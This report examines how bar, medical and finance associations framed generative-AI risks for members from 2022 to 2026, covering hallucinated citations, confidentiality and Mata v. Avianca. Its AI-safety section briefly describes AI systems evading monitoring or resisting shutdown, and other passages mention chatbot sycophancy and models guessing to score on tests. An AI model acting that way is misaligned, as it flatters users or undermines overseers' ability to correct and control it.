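# How professional associations framed AI risk for their members after ChatGPT

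## What are professional associations, and what does it mean to frame a risk?

A professional association is a membership body that represents an occupation and advises its members. Lawyers, doctors, accountants and finance professionals all have them. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many of these bodies began to publish advice on generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text, images, sound or code on request. They told members which dangers to watch for and what to do about them. In law, numerous state and national bar associations had issued such advice by November 2026, according to Jones's *AI Legal Ethics and Responsibilities Tracker*, a country-by-country index that the privacy association IAPP maintains.

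How much weight members must give the advice depends on who issued it and in what form. An issuer's name doesn't reliably show its role, since a "bar association" may be a body that lawyers join by choice or one with official duties.

### Who issues the advice

The American Bar Association (ABA) is a voluntary association and cannot take away anyone's licence. Much of its influence comes from model texts that others copy. For example, the ABA adopted its Model Rules of Professional Conduct in 1983, and in 1987 Wyoming adopted its own rules, which largely followed them (Gifford, 2020, *ABA Formal Ethics Opinions*). A lawyer who breaks one of Wyoming's rules answers to the authorities in Wyoming.

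The State Bar of California, by contrast, is a professional regulator, a body with legal power to license, discipline or bar practitioners. It expected more than 24,000 discipline complaints in the 2026 fiscal year, according to its *Board Recommends NextGen Uniform Bar Exam*. But the California Supreme Court must adopt any change to the State Bar's conduct rules.

Accountancy also has an international standard setter, the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), which writes a code of ethics and leaves discipline to other bodies. When IESBA revised the code's provisions on technology, the Scottish accountants' institute ICAS announced in *IESBA revises Code of Ethics to respond to transformative effects of technology* that it would update its own code "in due course". The international standard therefore reaches Scottish accountants through the code of ICAS, which can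 discipline its members.

In American finance, the central example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). It is a self-regulatory organisation, which means it is an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its member firms under government supervision. Its members are brokerage firms, so most of what it publishes on AI puts the firm's duties ahead of the individual's.

### How binding the texts are

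Magazine columns and web articles have the least force, because no one faces discipline for ignoring them. For example, Gifford, who was Wyoming's bar counsel, used a column in the state bar's journal to recommend the ABA's ethics opinions to lawyers who seldom consulted them.

An ethics opinion carries more weight. It is a committee's published interpretation of how existing conduct rules apply to a new situation, and it is usually advisory. The Washington State Bar Association's *Advisory Opinions* describes its opinions this way, while the state's supreme court sets the rules themselves. California's opinions are not binding, but the State Bar of California notes in *Ethics Opinions* that the state's courts frequently cite them, so a judge may later rely on an opinion that a lawyer chose not to follow.

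Regulatory notices are harder to classify. In June 2024 FINRA issued Regulatory Notice 24-09 on generative AI and stated that it created no new requirements and no new interpretations of existing ones. But the notice pointed to rules that FINRA can enforce, including the rule that every firm must have a reasonable system of supervision. A firm that ignores generative AI may therefore still break one of these rules.

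Enforceable rules are the strongest form that a professional text can take, and California shows how slowly guidance can become a rule. The State Bar published practical guidance on generative AI in November 2023. In August 2025 the state's supreme court directed it to consider writing the principles of that guidance into the conduct rules. The court also asked about "agentic" tools, which LawSites' *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) describes as systems that plan and execute tasks with little or no human intervention. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which went out for comment in June 2026, proposed changes to six rules, mainly in the explanatory comments printed beneath each one. In December 2026, three years after the guidance appeared, the amendments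 were out for comment again and had not yet been adopted.

### How a language model makes errors and exposes data

Most of this advice concerns chatbots that run on large language models. Developers train these models by feeding a network of simple processing units an enormous quantity of text and having it repeatedly predict the next word. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a second stage in which developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. In the basic process, the model responds to a user's request by generating a likely continuation piece by piece, without looking up facts in a record.

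The result can be a hallucination, which is plausible output that is false or has no source, such as an invented court case. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains why some errors disappear with more training and others persist. Spelling follows consistent patterns, so a large model rarely gets it wrong. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only if the date appears often enough in the training text. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a colleague's doctoral dissertation, it produced three different titles, all wrong. Legal citations have a regular format that is easy to imitate, but the names and page numbers in them are arbitrary, so an invented citation looks just like a real one.

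Testing makes matters worse. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare the models to students who guess on a hard exam. If a test counts only correct answers, a wild guess can earn a point and "I don't know" never does. OpenAI's figures for one test of factual recall show the effect:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (older) | 24% | 75% | 1% |
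| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model ranks first if only correct answers are counted, although it gave almost three times as many false ones. Newer systems hallucinate less, and developers can cut the rate further by connecting a model to a database of documents. But Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that such methods usually do not eliminate the failures, and listed citations of non-existent precedent among the documented cases. The usual professional remedy is independent verification, in which practitioners check AI output themselves before relying on it.

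Confidentiality risk arises from what a lawyer enters into a chatbot. When a lawyer pastes in a client's letter, the text usually goes to computers that the provider runs, and what happens to it there depends on the product. The State Bar of California's proposed comment on confidentiality directs lawyers to consider whether the provider keeps the data or trains models on it, how good the security is, and whether outsiders could get access. Training matters because a model trained on a document may later reproduce parts of it for somebody else. In Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, the ABA's ethics committee warned that tools that learn from their users risk improper disclosure even where only lawyers at one firm use them. Zuva's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* reproduces the passage. Checking the output doesn't prevent these exposures, because they happen before the chatbot responds.

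Both problems grow with AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal with limited human supervision. A person can catch a chatbot's mistake before using its answer, but an agent may already have acted on its mistake, for example by sending an email.

### AI safety and loss of control

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including harm from systems that escape human control. Its gravest concern is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down advanced AI systems. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), similarly describes humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires that the systems be outside anyone's control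 and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

Loss of control can also be active or passive. It is active when AI systems themselves undermine human control, for example by evading monitoring or resisting shutdown. It is passive when people hand over so many decisions that they lose control without any resistance from the AI. Bengio and colleagues confine their chapter to the active kind, whereas *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both. The choice of definition affects what counts as a warning about loss of control in professional guidance. A warning that doctors may rely too heavily on a diagnostic tool somewhat resembles passive loss of control, though one doctor's over-reliance is far smaller in scale than a whole society's.

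Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Some consider it implausible, and others think human extinction is possible. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues saw early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at the level loss of control would require. The Singapore document, from August, cites evidence that AI systems use limited control-undermining capabilities in certain scenarios, but treats this as evidence about components rather than proof that full loss of control is within reach.

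The worry about losing control of AI is old; the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it. It reached a mass audience in 2023. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the prize-winning computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but no leaders from Meta. The statement does not explain how AI might cause extinction, but press coverage linked it to loss of control. O'Brien (2023), in *Experts*, reported for the Associated Press that worries about AI systems outsmarting humans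 and running wild had intensified with the new chatbots. An association that wrote AI guidance after that date could hardly have missed the idea, so if its guidance left out loss of control, ignorance is unlikely to be the reason.

### What a frame is

Leaving something out is part of what communication scholars call framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, gave the most useful definition for this report. To frame is to select some aspects of reality and make them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable in order to promote a particular view. A full frame defines a problem, diagnoses its cause, passes a moral judgement and suggests a remedy. In Entman's example, American news during the cold war presented foreign civil wars as the problem and communist rebels as the cause, condemned the rebels' aggression as atheistic, and recommended American support for the other side.

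Small changes in wording can have large effects. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600, one with a certain result and the other a gamble. The certain result was chosen by 72 per cent of people when it was described as "200 people will be saved", but by 22 per cent when the same outcome was described as "400 people will die".

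Entman's four functions translate into five questions that a reader can put to any guidance document:

1. What is the harm?
2. Who suffers it?
3. What causes it?
4. Who must act?
5. What must they do?

The first two questions split his "problem" in two, because a harm to clients and a harm to the profession's reputation call for different advice. No separate question covers moral judgement. In professional guidance it mostly comes in with the fourth question, since whoever has the duty to act also takes the blame for not acting.

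Suppose an association published this guidance: "Members must check any figures from an AI tool before sending them to a client, because these tools make errors that could mislead the client." The harm is a decision based on wrong figures, and the client suffers it. The cause is the tool's errors. The member must act, and the action is to check the figures before sending them. The sentence contains all five answers and is sensible advice, but it gives no responsibility to the company that built the tool or the employer that bought it. It also assumes that a person will always see a draft before anything happens, so it doesn't cover an AI agent that sends the figures itself.

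Entman held that such omissions can guide an audience as much as what the text includes. He also warned against simply counting mentions. A risk is more salient in the opening paragraph than in a late footnote, although a single obscure mention can register strongly if it fits what readers already believe. Finding a frame in a text also does not show that it influenced anyone. We would need separate evidence from lawyers or doctors to know what they took from their associations' guidance.

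### Timeline, November 2022 to December 2026

Sources for the dates below include Mayer Brown's *FINRA Reminds Members of Regulatory Obligations When Using Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) for the FINRA notice, IESBA's *Technology-related Revisions to the Code* for the accountants' code, and the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* for the position in December 2026.

| Date | Event |
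|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT. |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the Statement on AI Risk. |
| November 2023 | The State Bar of California issues practical guidance on generative AI; the American Medical Association publishes principles for what it calls augmented intelligence. |
| 27 June 2024 | FINRA issues Regulatory Notice 24-09. |
| 29 July 2024 | The ABA issues Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. |
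| 15 December 2024 | IESBA's technology revisions to the ethics code take effect. |
| 22 August 2025 | The California Supreme Court directs the State Bar of California to consider AI rules and guidance on agentic tools. |
| 13 March 2026 | The State Bar's ethics committee approves its first proposed AI amendments, as LawSites reported. |
| 12 June 2026 | The committee approves a modified version for a second round of comment. |
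| December 2026 | The amendments are open for comment again, until 12 January 2027. |

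## What did bar associations tell lawyers?

Bar associations mostly told lawyers that their existing duties were enough to deal with generative AI. They stressed the dangers of invented citations, exposed client information and unfair bills. By June 2023, a small injury claim against an airline had produced a famous example of invented citations.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued Avianca in New York, alleging that a serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador. Avianca argued that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability. On 1 March 2023 Mata's lawyers filed a response citing court decisions in his favour, several of which ChatGPT had made up. Steven Schwartz had researched and written the response, but he couldn't practise in the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it under penalty of perjury.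 LoDuca had read it for style but hadn't looked up any of the cases.

Within two weeks, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases, and listed seven by name. The court searched for them too, without success, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce copies. He left the job to Schwartz, then signed an affidavit with excerpts attached, attributing them to an "online database" that he didn't name.

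One of the fakes, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had the names of real judges and a correctly formatted citation, but the citation and docket number belonged to other cases. The text began with a claim over the death of George Varghese, then switched to Anish Varghese, whom an airline had turned away from an overbooked flight. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". The fake decision also cited others that did not exist.

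Schwartz testified that he had tried to look up *Varghese* and couldn't find it. He assumed it was unpublished or hard to get, because it hadn't occurred to him that ChatGPT could invent a case. He also knew of free websites where anyone can enter a citation and read the decision.

In June 2023, Judge Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. They also had to write to each judge falsely named as the author of a fake opinion and enclose that opinion. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's order in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023) gave them 14 days to send Mata a copy of the court's opinion and a transcript of the hearing.

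Castel punished the lawyers for dishonesty as much as for carelessness. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, and wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had admitted the problem in March or April. He found bad faith because they avoided the truth and misled the court. LoDuca, for example, obtained extra time by falsely claiming to be on holiday. Castel also wrote that fake cases harm the opponent who pays to expose them, the client who loses real arguments, the judges whose names appear on them, and public trust in the courts. The lesson in most later guidance was simply that lawyers must verify what the tool gives them. In this case, that would have taken a few minutes and prevented everything that followed.

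### ABA Formal Opinion 512

The ABA's ethics committee issued its first opinion on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024. The opinion deals only with lawyers' own conduct, while the ABA's 2023 resolution on human control of AI also addressed developers. The committee applied six duties from the Model Rules to generative AI tools.

The committee advised that lawyers must reasonably understand what the particular tool can and cannot do, and keep that understanding current, but need not become AI experts. It said that how much a lawyer must check the tool's output depends on the tool and the task. A product designed for legal work, or a request for ideas, may need less checking than a general chatbot's answer to a legal question.

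Its example is a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. The lawyer first reads a smaller set of them and compares them with the tool's summaries. If those summaries are accurate, the lawyer does not necessarily have to read all the rest.

This is a sensible way to save time, but the committee did not say how large the sample should be or how many errors are too many. Suppose the lawyer checks 50 randomly chosen summaries and finds no errors. A tool that gets 3 per cent of summaries wrong would pass that test about one time in five, and would produce about 30 bad summaries in a set of 1,000. Whether that is acceptable to the client depends on what the summaries are for. The test also loses its value if the other contracts are of a different kind or the vendor later changes the model.

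However well an AI tool performs in tests, lawyers may not rely on it alone to advise clients, negotiate their claims or do anything else that requires a lawyer's personal judgement.

The committee also saw a risk that lawyers could one day fail clients by refusing to use generative AI. It thought it conceivable that lawyers would eventually need the technology to do certain tasks competently, much as they can hardly practise today without email. It did not name any task that already required generative AI.

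Its strictest advice on confidentiality concerned "self-learning" tools, which learn from their users. Such a tool could reveal one client's information to a colleague who is acting for another client and doesn't recognise where it came from. It said lawyers must therefore get the client's informed consent before entering information about the case. A standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough. The lawyer has to explain why the tool is useful, what information will go into it, and how others might use that information against the client. The lawyer doesn't need consent if they only ask for general ideas and enter nothing about the client.

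The committee said lawyers should, at a minimum, read and understand the terms of use and privacy policy of any tool they use, or consult someone who has.

The duty to communicate with clients is looser. A lawyer must disclose the use of AI if the client asks or the engagement terms require it. The lawyer must also consult the client if the tool's output will influence a significant decision, such as whether to settle based on an AI forecast of the trial. Much routine use falls outside these cases, so a client may never hear about it.

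Because lawyers owe courts a duty of candour, they must review the citations and legal analysis in anything they file and correct any errors beforehand. These errors include invented cases, real cases that the tool has misdescribed, and the omission of binding decisions that favour the other side. Lawyers therefore can't use the sampling shortcut for contracts when they prepare a court brief. The committee also reminded lawyers to check whether their court requires them to disclose the use of AI.

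As part of their duty to supervise, a firm's managers must set clear policies on AI and make sure that lawyers and other staff are trained. For outside products, the committee pointed to its earlier advice on outsourcing, which was to check a vendor's credentials and security and get a promise of confidentiality.

On fees, the committee held that lawyers who charge by the hour must charge for the time they actually spend. If a lawyer takes 15 minutes to enter the information for a draft, the client pays for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft. Lawyers cannot bill for the hours the tool saved, and they generally cannot bill for the time spent learning to use it. The committee added that it may be unreasonable to charge the same flat fee when AI has made the work much faster.

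A commentary on Thomson Reuters's website described most of the opinion as "relatively straightforward", essentially a reminder to be an ethical lawyer, but called the discussion of fees more concerning. Thomson Reuters has an interest in the question because it sells legal AI products, and a firm that must pass all its savings on to clients has less reason to buy them. Still, the incentive problem is real, since a lawyer on an hourly rate who finishes in one hour instead of five earns a fifth as much and may also have to pay for the software.

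### How often legal research tools make mistakes

To explain why verification matters, the committee cited a 2024 Stanford-led study of research tools from the main legal publishers. Although these tools draw on a database of real law, they hallucinated in 17 to 33 per cent of answers. The study defined hallucination broadly, including answers that cited a real source for something it didn't support. These errors are harder to catch than fake cases because the lawyer has to read the real decision to see the problem. At the lower rate of 17 per cent, a lawyer who asks six unrelated questions has about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one hallucinated answer.

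In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three legal research products and ChatGPT with lawyers who worked without AI. The AI products scored between 74 and 78 per cent overall, and the lawyers 69 per cent. The score combined accuracy with the quality of the sources and the usefulness of the answer, so it can't be compared with the Stanford hallucination rates to measure progress. The comparison did not include the largest legal publishers' tools, and both tests predate the models available in late 2026. Still, the Vals result suggests that a lawyer working without AI is a less reliable standard than much of the guidance assumed.

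### Florida, California and Europe

Florida and California both issued guidance before the ABA did. The Florida Bar's Opinion 24-1, of January 2024, permits lawyers to use generative AI if they protect confidential information, provide accurate and competent work, bill properly and obey the rules on advertising. Its advice on consent differs from the ABA's. Florida recommends that lawyers get informed consent before disclosing confidential information to any outside AI program, even if the program doesn't learn from its users.

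The advertising condition is more unusual. A law firm with a chatbot on its website must tell visitors that they're dealing with an AI program, not a lawyer or employee. The risk here is to members of the public, who may believe that a lawyer has advised them. In December 2026 the Florida Bar proposed separate limits on AI agents (Robert, 2026, *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*).

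California's guidance of November 2023 is a chart that sets practical advice beside each duty. It warns lawyers against relying too heavily on AI, because they cannot delegate professional judgement to it, and bars them from charging hourly fees for time that AI saves. The New York City Bar Association used the same format in August 2024. Its committee argued that "lawyers need guardrails and not hard-and-fast restrictions" in a developing area (NY Daily Record, 2024). It also distinguished closed systems, which keep information within a firm's own protected databases, from systems like ChatGPT that may share it.

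California has since revised its advice. The State Bar of California's *Agenda Item 6.3* traces the revision to an August 2025 request from the state supreme court. Wilson Elser's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance on AI Use* describes the main practical changes for firms, which should hold regular training and update their AI policies as systems become more autonomous. Lawyers should consider telling clients at the outset how they intend to use AI, and must obey a client who restricts it. The State Bar's first proposed rule changes of 2026 were stricter on verification than the ABA's sliding scale and, as LawSites reported, would have required lawyers to verify every AI output.

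American opinions usually start with the conduct rules and describe how AI might lead a lawyer to break one. The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE, 2025) instead began its October 2025 guide with seven groups of risks before turning to lawyers' obligations. These include the familiar risks of hallucination and exposed data, as well as several that are harder to tie to a single rule.

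One risk is sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with its user. A lawyer who asks whether an argument is strong may get a yes because the wording of the question suggested it. The CCBE links this to the duty of independence, since lawyers who rely on biased or flattering output may adopt its bias and stop giving impartial advice. Checking citations won't solve this, because every citation in a one-sided analysis may be correct.

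The CCBE warns that even developers cannot fully explain how their systems arrive at an answer, which makes the answer harder to check. It also points out that translation tools, PDF readers and text editors now often contain generative AI. A lawyer may therefore send client information to an AI provider without knowing it, even at a firm that bans ChatGPT.

The CCBE's advice is otherwise close to the ABA's. Lawyers should verify output "where the use case requires", so the amount of checking depends on the task, as it does under the ABA's advice. They should keep client data out of AI tools unless appropriate safeguards are in place, and be open about using AI if an informed client could reasonably be expected to object. The CCBE mostly left aside wider effects on society, though it raises the profession's dependence on a few dominant technology companies as a subject for the future in its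 closing pages.

The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, published guidance in January 2024. Its list of risks included anthropomorphism, the habit of treating a program as if it were a person. This helps to explain Schwartz's mistake, because he expected ChatGPT to have found each case somewhere, as a human researcher would have.

### New York's guidelines of October 2026

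By late 2026 lawyers had plenty of general advice, and newer guidance covered particular uses. The most extensive American example is the New York State Bar Association's 96-page *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the association's House of Delegates approved on 31 October. It builds on a 2024 task force report that, according to Legal Dive, encouraged lawyers to consider AI where it made them more effective, as long as they gave clients the chance to make an informed decision about it.

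Katz (2026) reports in *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers* that the association hopes the new guidelines will keep legal decisions "in human hands", make proceedings less biased and help prevent unauthorised legal practice. Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026) points out that the guidelines do not amend New York's Rules of Professional Conduct. A lawyer who ignores them can be disciplined only if the conduct also breaks an existing rule.

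The New York State Bar says lawyers may not charge clients for the time that AI saved or for the time it took to learn a new tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*. The ABA had taken much the same position in 2024, and the New York City Bar had already ruled out billing for saved time. The state guidelines put more emphasis on fees, though. Their commentary spends about eight pages on fees and only three on confidentiality, although it gives far more to competence and supervision. A likely reason for the change is that AI had by then greatly widened the gap between the hours a task used to take and the hours it now takes.

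The New York association has a separate guideline for bias, which also covers reliability and what the association calls consequential uses. Opinion 512 mentioned bias only in passing, in a point about poor training data. The New York guideline directly follows the one on competent use, under the same number, so the association treats bias as part of doing the job properly. Bias is also harder to check than a citation, because a lawyer can look up one case to see whether it exists but might need hundreds of outputs to see that a tool consistently undervalues the claims of one group of clients.

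The guideline on recording covers AI tools that record, transcribe and summarise conversations. These tools create a confidentiality risk even if nobody types anything into a chatbot, because they capture whatever people say in the meeting. An inaccurate summary may also become the only account anyone reads later.

The New York City Bar Association had addressed part of this problem in August 2026 in *Formal Opinion 2026-2*, which covers conversations with people who are not clients. Lawyers may use AI to record these conversations if they have permission, but the City Bar cautioned that this doesn't mean they should, as Law360's *NYCBA Cautions Against Recording Nonclient Calls* reported. The state guidelines contain a separate provision on AI agents.

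Part 161, a binding New York court rule in force since 1 June 2026, lets lawyers use AI to prepare court papers without disclosing it but requires them to review the papers carefully, according to the New York Unified Court System's *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System* (2026). A New York lawyer may therefore have to discuss AI use with a client even though the rule does not require telling the court.

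There are many such differences among the states. In August 2026 a New York City Bar committee called for a national framework within the ABA's Model Rules. Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* quotes the proposal's central principle, that AI tools "may assist legal work but cannot substitute for professional legal judgment". Each state would still decide whether to adopt the text.

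### Can lawyers check what vendors keep secret?

The most serious objection to this advice concerns confidentiality. The law professor Carol Needham (2025) argues in *Regulation of the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* that many bar associations and courts have told lawyers to investigate things they cannot find out. How a product handles the information its users enter is usually a trade secret, so a lawyer can ask the vendor but cannot confirm the answer.

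How far the objection applies depends on the wording, which varies a good deal among the American texts that Needham reviewed:

| Where | What lawyers must do about an AI tool's security |
|---|---|
| ABA | Read and understand the terms of use, privacy policy and related contract terms, or consult someone who has |
| Michigan, Missouri, Virginia | Take reasonable steps or make reasonable efforts to protect client information |
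| New Jersey | "Ensure the security" of the system before entering non-public client information |
| District of Columbia | Ensure that the product has adequate safeguards against unauthorised access and use |
| Kentucky | Ensure that the provider uses and keeps client information securely |
| Pennsylvania | Ensure strict confidentiality, and also that the training data are accurate, unbiased and ethically sourced |

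Lawyers can meet the ABA's minimum, since they can read a contract. But even a large firm with its own engineers could not give the assurance Pennsylvania demands about training data, because a model's training text is enormous and its developer rarely publishes it. Needham also criticises a federal judge in New York who faulted lawyers for failing to identify the inputs behind a ChatGPT answer about legal fees.

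Kentucky's opinion shows how hard the duty is to apply. It makes the lawyer responsible for ensuring security and suggests that a written promise from the provider may be enough, but it also says that determining whether the information stayed confidential may be "difficult, or even impossible."

Needham describes image generators that produced pictures of the cartoon character SpongeBob SquarePants when asked for an "animated sponge wearing pants." She reasons that if a tool can reproduce copyrighted material, an opponent who tries the right prompts might extract a lawyer's confidential inputs. The comparison probably overstates the risk. A famous cartoon appears in training data many thousands of times and a client's letter perhaps once, so the letter is much less likely to be reproduced. But a lawyer can't measure that risk without information from the vendor.

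A common response is to rely on contracts. The District of Columbia Bar says paying customers can often negotiate better terms than users of free products, including a promise that the provider will not keep their questions or the answers. Needham favours such terms as a minimum, but says the lawyer still can't see whether the company obeys them. If a breach is discovered, the contract at least gives the client someone to sue.

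Defenders of the guidance could also point out that lawyers have stored client files with outside cloud companies for years without inspecting the machines. Needham answers that AI companies have different incentives. A cloud company and its customer both want the files kept safe, whereas an AI company could improve its product by training on what lawyers enter, and may be tempted to do so even if its contract forbids it. The distinction is fair, although a company that sells mainly to law firms would also risk losing its customers if they found out.

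The CCBE acknowledges that providers may invoke trade secrets to withhold information. A lawyer can always follow its advice to keep client data out of a tool that lacks appropriate safeguards, but this makes the tool much less useful, since most legal work is about a particular client's facts. The lawyer must also still decide which safeguards are appropriate, so the advice only partly solves Needham's problem.

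Her own solution is to shift most of the investigation to those who regulate legal services, who would work with technical experts to examine the products once on behalf of everyone. In the meantime, she thinks bar associations should ask only for reasonable efforts and either list the steps that are enough or point lawyers to a regularly updated resource. This interim measure would be fairly easy to carry out. Examining the products centrally would be harder, because bodies that license lawyers generally have no power to make technology companies open their systems. They might still get access by recommending only products whose makers agree to an inspection, but they would have to repeat the inspection whenever a product changed significantly.

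## What did medical associations tell doctors?

Medical associations told doctors to treat AI as an assistant and to keep the final say over patient care. They also made many demands of others. Among these associations, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of physicians in the United States, wrote the most detailed texts on AI, and it directed most of its AI policy at governments, developers and health insurers. The AMA is a voluntary association and the states license doctors, so a doctor can ignore its AI policies without losing a licence. The policies matter more to the AMA's staff, because they determine what the staff lobby for.

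### From misinformation to a full policy

The AMA's House of Delegates, where physicians and medical students vote on policy, first responded to ChatGPT in June 2023. Some doctors had warned that spring that AI might threaten human existence, but the delegates focused on false medical advice. They voted to work with the federal government to protect patients from it, and asked for recommendations on large language models within a year. When it announced the vote, the AMA told physicians to use ChatGPT and similar products with caution, because fabricated answers could harm patients and expose doctors to added liability.

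The AMA followed in November 2023 with a set of principles drafted by its Council on Legislation, which prepares positions for lobbying. It announced that the principles would guide its dealings with the administration, Congress and industry. The ABA later left generative AI to its ethics committee, which interprets members' duties, and this choice of committee accounts for much of the difference between the two associations.

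In June 2024 the AMA's trustees asked the delegates to turn the principles into official policy. Their proposal, Board Report 15, appears in the AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* (2024). The Hospitalist reported that the delegates couldn't agree and put off the decision until November. Christopher Libby, an emergency physician in Los Angeles, objected that doctors could hardly tell patients about AI they didn't know they were using. He asked how many people in the room could tell when their electronic records system was using an algorithm. Steven Kroft, the editor of a pathology journal, thought the trustees had neglected fake research papers, which language models make easier to write and harder to detect. Such papers can end up in the evidence doctors use to choose treatments.

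The delegates adopted a revised policy on 12 November 2024. The final text, in the AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, differs from the June draft on several points:

| Subject | June 2024 draft | November 2024 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Human checks | Clinical decisions need set points at which a human can intervene | The human must be a licensed physician who could do the work without AI |
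| Telling patients about AI | Required whenever AI directly affects care, access to care or medical decisions | Depends on the risk, and centres on decisions at the point of care |
| Labels on AI-written content | All health care content | Content meant for patients |
| Confidential data in prompts | Banned | No ban |
| Scientific papers | No provision | Journals should require disclosure of AI use and refuse AI systems as authors |

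Only four of the policy's 43 lettered provisions expressly instruct practising clinicians, while seven concern only insurers. Under those four, doctors should apply their own judgement earlier when more harm is possible, and think carefully before using a tool whose developer withholds key information. They should use generative AI only if its developer has told them enough about it, and be ready to explain the limits of chatbots to patients who consult them. Some other provisions also place duties on doctors in practice, such as the requirement that physicians review anything AI writes on their behalf.

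### Oversight and the qualified human

The trustees began with gaps in the law. By May 2024 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared 882 medical devices that use AI, most of them in radiology. But the FDA doesn't regulate a general chatbot that a doctor asks for possible diagnoses, unless the chatbot meets the legal definition of a medical device. Other agencies had only partial powers. The delegates therefore called for national rules and rejected voluntary promises from developers as insufficient.

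In the clinic, the policy calls for stricter checks where AI could do more harm. For example, a doctor might wait until the end of the day to review how a program sorted routine messages, but should assess a program's recommendation for surgery before anyone builds a treatment plan around it. With few exceptions, the policy requires that someone be able to intervene or override the AI.

The November policy requires the person checking the AI to be a licensed physician with the training to provide the same service independently. This safeguard matters because a reviewer who can't read a scan unaided is unlikely to notice when the AI has misread it. But deskilling, the loss of professional skill through reliance on a tool, would weaken the safeguard. If radiologists stop reading scans unaided, fewer will remain qualified to check the AI.

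Nurse practitioners diagnose and prescribe without a physician's supervision in many states, but they would not count as qualified humans under the definition in the AMA's policy.

### What doctors tell patients and developers tell doctors

The AMA answered Libby's objection by limiting the duty of disclosure to AI that affects medical decisions or access to care. Patients may ask for a licensed clinician to review the result. A hospital that lets patients deal directly with an AI program must tell them at the start that it is AI. Florida has a similar requirement for law firms with chatbots.

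The trustees stressed that disclosure is not the same as informed consent. A patient learns that AI influenced a recommendation, but the doctor doesn't need specific permission to use it. The trustees thought requiring informed consent would bring paperwork and delay care. The ABA was stricter in one respect, since it requires a client's informed consent before a lawyer enters case information into a self-learning tool.

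The AMA's trustees relied on its existing Code of Medical Ethics instead of writing new ethical duties for AI. The code requires physicians to tell patients about tools that influence treatment recommendations. The trustees also gave a more self-protective reason for openness, that it helps establish who was at fault when something goes wrong.

The AMA has a much longer list for developers, who should tell buyers which patients the product is for, what data they trained it on, how they tested it and with what results, what its known risks are, and whether they had conflicts of interest. The AMA wants the law to require these disclosures where feasible. This is better than Pennsylvania's demand that lawyers vouch for a tool's training data, because it puts the burden on the company that has the information.

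The AMA can't compel developers to answer. Until a law does, a doctor's main remedy is to refuse the product, which many doctors can't do. The trustees acknowledged that employed physicians may have to use whatever AI their hospital has bought or built into its records system. Delegates have also asked for doctors themselves to be told "whenever AI is used in the delivery of clinical care", according to the AMA's *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians*.

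### Generative AI and patient data

The AMA told health care organisations to adopt policies on generative AI before using it. Those policies should address seven risks: false answers, outdated or incomplete training data, lack of oversight, bias, loss of privacy, cyberattacks and physicians' liability. The trustees added that a chatbot may give different answers about the same patient on different days. Asking it again is therefore a poor way to check its first answer.

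Medical associations also worried about patients who consult chatbots themselves. Doctors can't check the AI output a patient reads at home, so the AMA asked them to counsel patients on the limits of AI advice. It expected developers to provide a way to report false information and to accept responsibility for what their tools produce.

The June draft would have banned confidential information from prompts. The AMA did not explain why it dropped the ban, but the rule would have been hard to follow, because a program can't summarise a consultation or draft a letter about a patient without information about the patient. The final policy relies on the law and on contracts, including an agreement that brings the AI company under HIPAA, the main American law on the privacy of health records.

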